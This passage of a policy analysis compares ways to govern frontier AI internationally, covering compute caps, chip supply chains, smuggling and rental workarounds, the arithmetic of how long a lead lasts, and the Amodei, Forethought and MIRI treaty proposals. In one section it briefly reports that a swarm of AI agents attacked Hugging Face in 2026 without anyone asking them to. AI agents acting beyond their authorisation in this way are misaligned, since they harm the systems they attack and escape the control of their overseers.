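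Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the AI supply chain with the nuclear trade. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a set of governments that coordinate their nuclear exports. Each of the dual-use items it controls, meaning items with both civilian and military uses, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Many steps in the AI supply chain, however, have only one to three companies. The few governments that host these companies, all of them democracies, could therefore restrict the supply of advanced chips.

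The comparison counts manufacturers, so it measures how easily governments could control new chips. They would have much less control over the millions of chips already in use. Belfield also assumes that progress will keep depending on ever more compute. He says his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or if developers learned to spread a training run over many distant sites.

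### Ways around the chip barrier

China has the strongest reason to build its own supply chain. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output amounts to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

Even that output depends partly on foreign parts. Engineers who took apart Huawei's leading chip of 2025 found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of such parts in 2026. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If in 2028 it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China made for it, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

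These percentages understate China's ability to exceed a fixed training cap, because a state could do that without matching Nvidia. On paper, 880,000 H100-equivalents are enough for about thirty simultaneous 100-day runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each. Huawei's less mature software would waste more of that capacity, and Chinese companies need many of the chips to serve their customers, but a single run would take only about a thirtieth of the total.

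Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If Colossus 2 has reached its planned 1.4 million H100-equivalents, Horinger has just under 100,000, about as many as the sixteenth state used.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers also brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its middle estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of all the compute in the country. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch says this gap is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips, though mismatched trade records can have innocent causes too. National shares of compute are also uncertain, since a third of China's total may have been smuggled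 in.

China can also buy some advanced chips legally, depending on US export decisions. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of Nvidia's H200, which McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, describes as the most powerful AI chip ever approved for export to China. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years. Developers who cannot get Western chips can still train on domestic ones at a higher cost.

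Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. According to ChinaTalk, most of the compute available to China comes from domestic companies and remote use through the cloud, while legal imports and smuggling contribute less. Export controls that keep a chip out of China don't prevent an engineer in Shanghai from renting the same chip in another country. An agreement could deal with this more easily than with smuggling, because data centre owners know who their large customers are. The agreement would have to include either the country where the data centre is located or the owner's home country.

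The last workaround, *distillation*, needs few chips. A developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers, so the stronger model's owner has already paid for much of the learning. Companies can close suspicious accounts, but a distiller can look like any other heavy customer. It is hard to tell how much distillation has helped Chinese developers, because they have plainly done plenty of their own research too. Because distillation relies on a stronger model, it helps developers follow the leaders rather than overtake them.

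### Why the list may lengthen

A state with no hope of getting 100,000 advanced chips might still get a few thousand. That could be enough later, because training methods keep improving. Researchers disagree about how fast. Estimates start at about a threefold gain a year, and some are sixfold or higher. A gain of six means that a developer needs a sixth of the compute to reach the same capability one year later:

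compute needed after *t* years = compute needed today ÷ (yearly gain)ᵗ

With a sixfold gain each year, a fixed capability needs 1/36 of the compute after two years. The sixteenth state's run would then shrink from 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to 10²⁵, a tenth of the cap, and take about 2,800 chips instead of 100,000. With a threefold annual gain, it would shrink to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and take about 11,000 chips. The run would fall under the cap after about nine months at the faster rate and about 14 months at the slower one.

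Developers can differ in training efficiency by more than several years of average progress. In Epoch AI's data, two models from early 2025 have almost the same score on the capabilities index, about 139. Grok 3, from the American company xAI, took about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. DeepSeek-R1, from China, took about 4 × 10²⁴, roughly a ninetieth as much. The comparison somewhat favors R1, which reasons at length before answering and so needs more compute each time someone uses it. The fifteen democracies' cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would still have prohibited Grok 3's training run but allowed R1's, which used a twenty-fifth of the limit.

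The later Chinese models are also evidence against the cap. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, which scored 145 in December 2025, took 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If China had been a party to the agreement, its developers could have used twenty times that much compute without reaching the limit. To cover such models, the parties would have to lower the cap as methods improved.

Better data can also reduce the compute needed to train a model. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches xAI's Grok 4 on several tests, although Grok 4 has nearly ninety times as many parameters, and attributes this to careful selection and cleaning of OLMo's training text. These results don't show that the two models are equally capable overall, and small models often do well on narrow tests.

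Efficiency gains may be slower under an agreement, because some come from large experiments, which a cap would forbid or make less worthwhile. Without an agreement, efficiency also helps the leaders, who combine better methods with more chips, so a small state that reaches last year's frontier is still behind this year's. A cap limits the members' compute, while better methods let more and more states reach the level at which the members are capped.

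Finke notes that a compute cap does not pause AI development, because better algorithms and data still improve the models trained under it. The members would therefore continue to advance, but more slowly.

### How long a lead lasts

Take the seven-month lead that Finke assumes for the United States over China, and suppose that the members of an agreement carry on at half speed while China stays outside at its present pace. Each month the members make half a month's progress and China makes a full month's, so the gap closes by half a month. In general:

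months until outsiders draw level = lead ÷ (outsiders' speed − members' speed)

If members slowed to half of today's pace while outsiders kept to it, a seven-month lead would last 7 ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 14 months, and a four-month lead would last eight. At three-quarters of today's pace, the members' seven-month lead would last 28 months. If they stopped altogether, it would last seven.

As long as the outsiders keep to their present pace, the delay by the time they draw level equals the members' original lead, whatever speed the members choose. If the members work at half speed, the outsiders draw level after 14 months. The members' models are then as good as they would have been after seven months at full speed, so the agreement has delayed them by seven months. If the members work at three-quarters speed, the outsiders draw level after 28 months, and the delay is again seven months.

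The formula leaves out how the members' slowdown affects outsiders. In Gan's model, a six-month lead lasts 12 months after the leader halts, whereas the formula would give six. An inflow of companies and cheaper chips would instead speed outsiders up. If China sped up by a quarter, the 14 months would fall to a little over nine and the delay to less than five.

The lead is also uncertain. Since 2023 it has ranged from four to 14 months, and it is measured by comparing released models, so either side could have a better model that it hasn't released. A government that relied on the average could have half the time it expected.

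The members can do little about most of this on their own, but the outsiders' speed makes a large difference. If China slowed to three-quarters of its present pace while the members stayed at half speed, it would catch up after 28 months instead of 14, and the delay would double to 14 months. If China accepted the members' half speed, it would not catch up.

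## Why would democracies agree among themselves first?

Supporters of a democracies-first agreement would begin without China, even though slowing AI development there would gain more time than anything a coalition could do alone. They mostly doubt that Beijing would accept a serious limit now, or keep to one. They would start with governments that already work together, then use the group's chips, markets and technical lead to draw in the rest.

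### Amodei's coalition

The best-known plan is in Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power, and writes that a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. He therefore wants the most powerful countries to be democracies, or at least to have strong protections against AI-driven repression.

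Members of his coalition would share chips and chip-making equipment, work together to keep both from adversaries, and coordinate their safety rules. In the United States, he wants outside experts to test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks.

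Every member would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt domestic safeguards like those he proposes. These include a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and an end to bulk surveillance using data bought from private companies. Anyone facing action by the government would have a right to AI as capable as the government's own.

Amodei would begin with "ideologically aligned democracies" and gradually admit less natural partners that were "prepared to meet the coalition's standards". He writes, "Ideally, the entire world would eventually join." Membership would thus depend at first largely on a country's form of government, and later more on its conduct. China might find the standards for conduct nearly as hard to meet as a requirement to be a democracy. The Communist Party could perhaps accept rules on testing, but the safeguards against repression would take away tools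 it uses to govern.

### Evaluators, democracies, then everyone

In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked them to. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm with similar flaws could cause catastrophic damage. He also saw AI speeding up the development of its own successors. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress and proposed three steps:

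1. Each frontier company admits *embedded evaluators*, outside experts with "employee-like access" who check its safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

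Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Coordination between companies is legally harder because competitors who agree to slow down may break competition law. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* reports that Amodei wants an antitrust waiver. He also wants companies to start setting standards voluntarily because laws take time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026) reports that he thinks democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows.

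For the global step, Amodei describes a ladder of possible agreements. On the lowest rung, governments would ban certain dangerous uses, such as AI help with biological weapons. On the next, they would test models for acute risks before release, and above that they would set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. The top rung is a broad limit on AI progress, which he thinks is unlikely because the reward for cheating could be enormous. According to Kumari, Amodei's general condition is that an agreement needs strong verification unless it is so limited that cheating would not bring an existential military advantage.

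Amodei writes that "the steps do not need to be taken strictly in order," and governments have not followed the order. In November, Amodei (2026) welcomed the White House's moves towards a US-China hotline for AI incidents in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, while the democracies still had no binding agreement among themselves on frontier training. He again rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

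Amodei's company, Anthropic, could profit from these measures. Chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors. A limit on the pace of progress could also preserve the current ranking, and Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning at the time. Anthropic filed a draft for a stock-market listing in early June, the same month as the coalition essay, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Karpf adds in his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the listing.

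But Anthropic held this position before the filing. At the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, it was already saying that democratic societies must lead in AI. Amodei also wants governments to be able to block models, including Anthropic's. His commercial interest is a good reason to check his claims about China and Anthropic against other evidence, but it does not refute them.

### Nine founding members

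Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which the research group describes as work in progress, gives a more detailed design. It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Forethought wants a coalition of governments to build AGI in a single project that contracts the work to one or more companies.

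The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip supply. Members would stop frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* requires permission for any run above 10²⁷ FLOP, a threshold ten times the fifteen democracies' cap.

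Forethought chooses the founders for their usefulness, but other states could join later, and the draft invites China by name. A state that stayed outside would still receive a share of the profits and access to some models, as long as it verifiably stayed below the line and did not attack members. A state that did not meet these conditions would lose all AI-related trade.

Forethought prefers democratic control to a project led by the UN. It thinks a democratic coalition is more feasible, would make fewer concessions to authoritarian states, and could not be deadlocked in the Security Council. It also thinks democracies are more likely to reflect on moral questions, compromise and trade. It concedes that a democratic project would be less legitimate and less likely to include China, which could lead to a race or a conflict. In a footnote, the author reports becoming more hesitant about the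 whole idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as intended.

### Small groups and quick agreements

Among nine founders there are 36 pairs of governments that might disagree, compared with 18,528 among the 193 UN members. Negotiators work in blocs, so the difficulty does not grow quite that fast, but few diplomats would dispute that small groups agree sooner. Forethought gives the example of Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States and a group of partners founded in 1964 and then opened to more members.

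The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and in 1971 set up a rival satellite network, Intersputnik, with its allies. Having two satellite networks did little harm, but a rival AGI project would add a second source of catastrophic risk and give both sides a reason to hurry.

A small group can agree faster than a large one, whether or not its members are democracies. The United States and China are only two countries, and together they have most of the world's AI compute. But a small group can also stall if its most important member objects. Kumari reports that after Amodei's September essay, Donald Trump opposed a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". A coalition of democracies would cover very little frontier development without the United States.

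### Courts, reporters and employees

Suppose a company in one of the fifteen democracies secretly trains a model above the cap. Hundreds of engineers might know, and any of them could tell a regulator or a reporter. An opposition politician could demand hearings, and a court could order the company to stop. In an autocracy, an engineer who speaks out risks prison, and a state laboratory may answer to no independent court. Other members of an agreement would therefore have more ways to learn of cheating in a democracy, even before sending an inspector.

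People inside American AI companies do speak up. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models, was also able to investigate the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack and published its findings in August.

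But the attack came from an American company's agents, and Amodei acknowledges similar, less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic. Openness made these failures public but didn't prevent them. The public record is probably lopsided, because a Chinese developer that had such an incident might never disclose it. We therefore can't judge from a count of known incidents which political system produces safer AI.

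Democratic checks can also be slow. The US National Security Agency began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk in 2001. Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked proof of it to reporters in 2013, and a federal appeals court ruled the collection unlawful in 2015. These checks worked, but they took fourteen years, and a forbidden training run might be over in a hundred days.

Embedded evaluators could shorten the wait. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf objects that bank supervisors matter because a government can impose serious penalties. A bank examiner also works for the regulator, whereas The New Indian Express describes an AI evaluator as invited, badged and contracted by the company it examines. According to the blogger thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by December the companies were letting evaluators in but not giving them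 full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. A law could fix much of this, but for now evaluators depend heavily on the companies' goodwill.

### Do democracies keep their treaties?

Political scientists have tested the reliability of democracies mostly by studying military alliances. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, studied alliances between 1816 and 1944 and used the terms of each treaty to decide whether a war had triggered its obligations. Democracies broke their promises less often than other states. However, Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, found that democracies were less likely than other states to come to the aid of allies in conflicts. They argue that majorities shift in a democracy, so a new government may not want to keep its predecessor's commitments.

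Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) tested that explanation in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* by looking at what happened to alliances when a leader with a different base of supporters took power. Autocracies became more likely to break the alliance after such a change, but democracies did not.

A training cap would be more like an economic treaty, since firms at home would bear the cost year after year. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, studied an International Monetary Fund rule that forbids governments to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. Governments with a strong rule of law complied more. Among governments with a similar rule of law, the more democratic ones complied no better and may have complied less. Von Stein (2005) reanalysed the IMF evidence in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* and argued that states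 that accept the rule already differ from those that don't, so good compliance may partly reflect which states chose to accept it.

Democracies do better with human rights treaties. *Do International Human Rights Treaties Improve Respect for Human Rights?* (Neumayer 2005) found that the more democratic a country was, the more improvement in human rights was associated with ratification. But these treaties are fairly easy for a democracy to comply with, because its own courts and campaigners already press for the same rights. Voters may not press for a training cap in the same way if they like the products it delays.

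The study that comes closest to finding no difference between democracies and autocracies is about military threats. *Autocratic Audience Costs* (Weeks, 2008) measures the credibility of threats by how often the threatened state responded with force. Threats from one-party states were about as credible as those from democracies, which Weeks attributes to party elites who can punish a leader for backing down. Threats from personal dictatorships were less credible. China is a one-party state, but Xi Jinping has concentrated power in his own hands, so it is hard to say which result applies to it.

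The evidence for independent courts is clearer than the evidence for elections. None of it concerns AI, and studies of regime type and nuclear weapons programmes are also mixed.

Democracies also leave treaties openly. The United States has left the Paris climate agreement twice. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines because they feared Russia, which never joined it. All five followed the treaty's exit procedure. An open withdrawal does less damage than a secret breach, such as the Soviet Union's violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, because the other members can see it and respond.

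### The fear of permanent repression

Amodei worries that AI could deepen autocracy and possibly make it permanent. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but an automated drone army might obey. AI could also analyse enough data to infer the private details of every citizen's life. Anthropic argued more broadly, in a May 2026 paper about two possible futures for 2028, that democracies must lead because the leading countries can shape the rules and norms that govern AI.

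Keeping an autocracy out of a safety agreement does not protect its people from repression. A government can already monitor its citizens with chips it has and models well behind the frontier. Denying it more chips might limit the scale of surveillance, but democracies could restrict chip sales with or without a treaty. The fear of repression is therefore a much better reason for export controls than for limiting membership to democracies.

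In his September essay, Amodei also warned that a Chinese lead could let China "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, replies that Amodei asserts this danger more than he demonstrates it. He argues that someone must still design the drones, mine the minerals, build the factories and train the units. He agrees that democracies need strong defences and should not stop while China continues, but he wants Amodei to specify which capability, how large a gap and how long a lead would be decisive.

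Democracies can turn repressive too, and Amodei's domestic safeguards are meant to prevent that. Forethought thinks a coalition is safer than a single democracy, because few democratic leaders want to be dictators and it is very unlikely that most of a coalition's leaders would want to at once. If each of the nine founding leaders had an independent 10% chance of such ambitions (an invented figure), the chance that at least six had them would be less than 1 in 15,000.

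Forethought's voting rules weaken this protection. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could settle ordinary decisions alone, so the relevant chance for those decisions is still 10%. But major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights (its trained parameters), would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders, so four allies could block a president who wanted to misuse the project. The leaders' chances are also probably not independent, since authoritarian movements in different countries learn from each other.

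### Bargaining as a bloc

Forethought wants the smaller democracies to unite before they talk to Washington. The Netherlands alone could threaten to withhold chip-making machines, but a group could also threaten to close its markets or keep its citizens from working on American projects. Forethought admits that many of these threats look unlikely today, but thinks they would become more plausible if governments believed AGI was close and feared losing all influence over it.

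A united bloc could also pressure outsiders. Amodei wants to make membership steadily more attractive and exclusion more damaging, and the chip supply chain gives democracies unusual leverage to do this. According to The Indian Express, he argues that a wider American lead over the next three to five years could give both sides more room to negotiate limits.

China can push back against pressure. It refines most of the world's rare earths, which makers of electronics and weapons need. In October 2025 it announced strict new export controls on them, then suspended the controls a month later as part of a truce with Washington. Pressure may also harden attitudes. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calling Amodei's plan an attempt to exclude China from AI governance. Falcucci's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic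 CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, cites research in which negative portrayals of an adversary made the public more resistant to cooperating with it against common threats.

A column in The New Indian Express makes a related objection, using a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In an outcome called Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up. The follower stops sprinting when it comes to expect a catastrophe to do more harm, not when it has fewer chips. The columnist complains that Amodei spends three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. If the model is right, evidence of danger would do more to change China's behaviour than tighter chip controls. But the controls could still slow the sprint.

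A strict democracy test would also exclude some useful partners, such as the United Arab Emirates, with its Abu Dhabi campus, and Singapore, where Micron makes memory chips. Forethought leaves Taiwan, a democracy and the home of TSMC, off its list of founders because it thinks this would make China more likely to join. Taiwan could still apply later.

### Spending the lead on safety

In January 2026, Amodei wrote that restricting chip sales to China would give democracies a "buffer" to build AI more carefully, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.'s Direst Risks* (2026). In his September essay, he estimated that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment research. Forethought thinks even a few months could be very valuable if they come when AI systems can already help with safety research.

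Some writers think America's lead is large enough to allow plenty of caution. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from November 2025, put the American advantage in compute at tenfold, equivalent to a lead of one to two years. It called the effect of safety rules on the race "so small that even the sign is uncertain". But that lead is inferred from chips, and the measured gap between released models has averaged only about seven months. Ordinary testing rules might cause a delay well short of seven months, but a long slowdown would use up the whole lead.

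A lead can disappear quickly if only members slow down. Amodei's November proposals include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). If each wait delayed the members by a full 90 days and outsiders carried on as before, the members would lose 270 days over three generations of models, about two months more than the lead.

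A lead also helps safety only if the leaders slow down. Amodei says Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Forethought would have the project go faster at first, with training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so that it could stop later. Forethought accepts that AGI would then arrive sooner. Members would accept more danger early in exchange for a pause that a future government might refuse to take.

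China could see the same lead as a threat. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine *Foreign Policy*. If Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

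## Why bring rival and authoritarian states in from the start, and what does that cost?

If democracies' lead in AI might frighten Chinese leaders into a reckless move, one remedy is to make China a founding member of the agreement. Chinese inspectors could then see what American companies were doing, and Chinese diplomats would have a say in the limits. Supporters of this approach disagree about whether to invite every state or only the few that could build a dangerous model.

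### Ryan's case for inviting everyone

Jordan Ryan, a former UN assistant secretary-general, replied to Amodei's coalition essay the month it came out. Ryan supports the half on domestic law, which would let a government ground an unsafe model as it grounds an unsafe aircraft, but he objects to the international half. Amodei repeatedly compares AI to nuclear weapons, but in Ryan's view he forgets that the nuclear age also produced a treaty and an inspection system meant for rivals as well as friends.

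Ryan reasons that governance has to reach as far as the harm does, but more states could suffer a catastrophe than could cause one. An engineered pathogen could kill people in all 193 UN members, while only a handful of them could train the model that helped to design it. An agreement could protect Bolivia without Bolivia's signature, but probably not without China's cooperation. Bolivia would still have a fair claim to be heard about a danger it did nothing to create. Ryan also demands that inspectors see the places where the risk arises, which would require only a few states to join.

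He also thinks states obey rules more readily if they helped to write them, and some laboratory evidence supports this. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, had students play a game in which each could gain by cheating the other. Groups voted on whether to fine cheats, and a computer sometimes overrode the vote and imposed or withheld the fine at random. The fine raised cooperation about 40% more when the group had chosen it than when the computer had imposed it. Governments may behave differently from students, though, and one vote in a small group counts for much more than one state's voice among 193.

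Ryan wants the UN General Assembly to start talks on verifying frontier AI before the next big jump in capability. Under his proposal, the states most exposed to biological and cyber attack, developing countries with little spare hospital capacity and weak cyber defences, would be central to setting testing standards. He notes that Amodei's essay mentions them only once, as possible recipients of benefits. A body broader than any one coalition could then restrict the most dangerous systems.

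The General Assembly can vote to start such talks, but it cannot impose the result. The new body could restrict an American or Chinese model only if that country's government allowed it, and Ryan does not explain why either government would. A forum of 193 governments may also come to focus on what most of them want, which before the Geneva session was capacity-building rather than safety.

### How Beijing answered

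Amodei's September essay called for slower progress, but it also asked Washington to keep chips and chip-making equipment from China and to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that the Chinese commerce ministry took this as more evidence that the United States seeks "technological hegemony in AI". She remarks that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as though it were White House policy.

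The Global Times asked three Chinese researchers for their views. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, complained that Amodei accepts slowing AI would eventually need China's cooperation, yet tries to slow China down and openly seeks a wider American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

Governments have combined cooperation and containment before. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted sales of strategic technology to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. The superpowers signed their first agreements to limit nuclear arms in 1972, while those restrictions were in force. But the Soviet Union had by then roughly caught up in nuclear missiles, so a freeze protected the parity it had worked for. Amodei would widen the gap first and negotiate afterwards. Xiang's complaint has some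 merit here, because a limit that preserved the gap would offer China little.

China officially objected to exclusive groups before Amodei proposed his plan. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI development. It also said that every country, whatever its social system, has an equal right to develop AI. In November 2026 Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, warned the Security Council against technological barriers and confrontation between blocs.

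This principle has limits in practice. China has belonged since 2004 to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an exclusive group of exporters, and has helped keep India out on the grounds that India never joined the nuclear nonproliferation treaty. Beijing evidently tolerates a closed group that it belongs to and that admits states based on their conduct.

China does not deny that AI is dangerous. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reports that its foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering". But a day later a ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that governments should promptly strengthen safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", and that no country or company could find effective solutions alone. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) adds that Chinese authorities had just published a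 third version of their AI safety framework. Singer thinks the refusal to slow down reflects the rivalry with Washington and may change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. This is a plausible guess, since Amodei's own essay followed incidents at American companies.

### Membership by capability

A third option, between a club of democracies and a treaty for everyone, is to invite the states that could build what the agreement forbids. In 2009 Moisés Naím, then the editor of *Foreign Policy*, called the general idea "minilateralism". He suggested that for any global problem, governments should gather the smallest number of countries needed to have the largest possible effect on it.

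This rule would admit the sixteenth state at once if it were applied to the fifteen democracies' cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. It would also drop any of the fifteen that couldn't train a model with that much compute. Nobody would have to decide whether India is a democracy. But states that wanted a seat in the group would have one more reason to buy chips, and members would need to keep revising the list as training became cheaper.

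The number of states that must join also depends on how strict the cap is. A 100-day run at the fifteen's cap takes about 29,000 chips, but a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes only about 290, which a university or a mid-sized company could afford. A small group of capable states can therefore be enough only if the cap is loose, and a very strict cap needs nearly universal coverage.

### A treaty run by Washington and Beijing

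The most detailed plan for such a strict limit is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, believes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, would kill everyone if built with anything like today's methods. The paper's draft treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades.

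Under the draft, no party could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the fifteen democracies' cap. DeepSeek-R1 used about four times the draft's limit, but would have been well within the democracies' cap. Anyone planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to hand over the training code, give inspectors access to the data and use only approved techniques. American and Chinese inspectors in the data centre would both have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission.

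People could keep up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, without supervision. Larger clusters would have to be in monitored facilities. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 chips would take 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and almost five years to reach 10²⁴. The draft has a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models, and 16 unsupervised chips could reach that in about six months.

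Governments would also have to find the chips already in use. Scher and colleagues suggest combining sales records, data on electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblower reports. They also suggest tracking new chips from the factory, which is easier because few companies make them.

Better training methods would soon undermine a limit on compute alone. The proposal cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. It would therefore restrict research into better training methods and require interviews with the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do it. This restriction may be the hardest part to enforce, because researchers can think of better methods without a data centre.

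An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first two members. It could act only if both agreed, and either could veto decisions by the technical body that runs the inspections. In an emergency, the head of that body could act alone to change a training threshold, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

This arrangement gives inspectors the access Ryan wants, but most governments would have no say in the rules. A French laboratory would need permission from an American and a Chinese official for a fairly small training run, and France would have no vote on the council. Scher and colleagues reply that the agreement cannot work without the United States and China, and that it can adapt faster if few governments must approve each change. They expect the council to admit other states with special leverage.

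Taiwan, which makes most leading AI chips, could not easily sign a treaty that China leads. Taiwan is also outside the nuclear nonproliferation treaty, yet it considers itself bound by that treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States. One proposal is to do something similar for chips, so that Taiwan would be covered without being a member.

### Getting the other states to join

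Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. On these rough figures, China's membership would add about 18 months. For a halt lasting decades, the two founders would also have to bring in or hold back everyone else.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, whose members wrote the draft, describes how the coalition would encourage states to join. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for harmless purposes, and poorer ones would get technical help. The founders would pay for most of the monitoring in the early years, when there are many outsiders to watch and few members to share the cost. States that stayed out would lose access to chips and chip-making equipment, and their existing chips would gradually wear out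 or become obsolete. Members would also ban imports of their AI services.

The proposal would also make it illegal for members' citizens to help with banned research anywhere, so a researcher could not escape the rules by moving abroad. A training cap that applies only to companies would not prevent this.

If a state still tried to build superintelligence, the coalition could impose sanctions, then disrupt its computers, then seize or disable its hardware. Sanctions are ordinary pressure, but the later steps could amount to force. The UN Charter forbids force against another state except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Even if the United States and China agreed, France, Russia and the United Kingdom could each veto that approval. The founders might claim self-defence, but it would be hard to show that a training run was an armed attack or about to become one.

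Under MIRI's rule, a member that wanted to leave would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, and the coalition could still act against it afterwards. This is meant to ensure that leaving brings no advantage in the race, whereas Finke's four-month exit is meant to free members quickly if an outsider catches up. It is hard to see how anyone would enforce MIRI's rule against the United States or China, which together have most of the chips and each hold half of the council.

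### What the founders would give up

A common cap on training compute helps whichever side is behind. If the United States and China both stopped at 10²⁴ FLOP, American companies could no longer use their much larger stock of chips to train better models. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan gives up the American lead. It is easier to imagine China agreeing to the cap because it would gain from this, but harder to imagine the United States doing so.

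Verification would also expose secrets. Chinese inspectors would examine American companies' training code, and American inspectors would do the same in China. The draft forbids inspectors to carry away data or storage devices and requires a log of what they open, but they could still remember useful methods. Since both governments must approve each medium-sized run, either could also block a commercial rival's run on the pretext of safety.

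The risk of repression would trouble Amodei most. A treaty that included China would probably have to leave out his coalition's safeguards against repression. It could even help a police state, since governments would track chips and monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues accept this danger but argue that the present course is worse, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. Their argument depends on someone soon building a superintelligence that obeys its owners, which they consider unlikely without years of further research.

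Political will is also missing. According to the 2025 paper, neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. The paper proposes starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### Do more members mean weaker rules?

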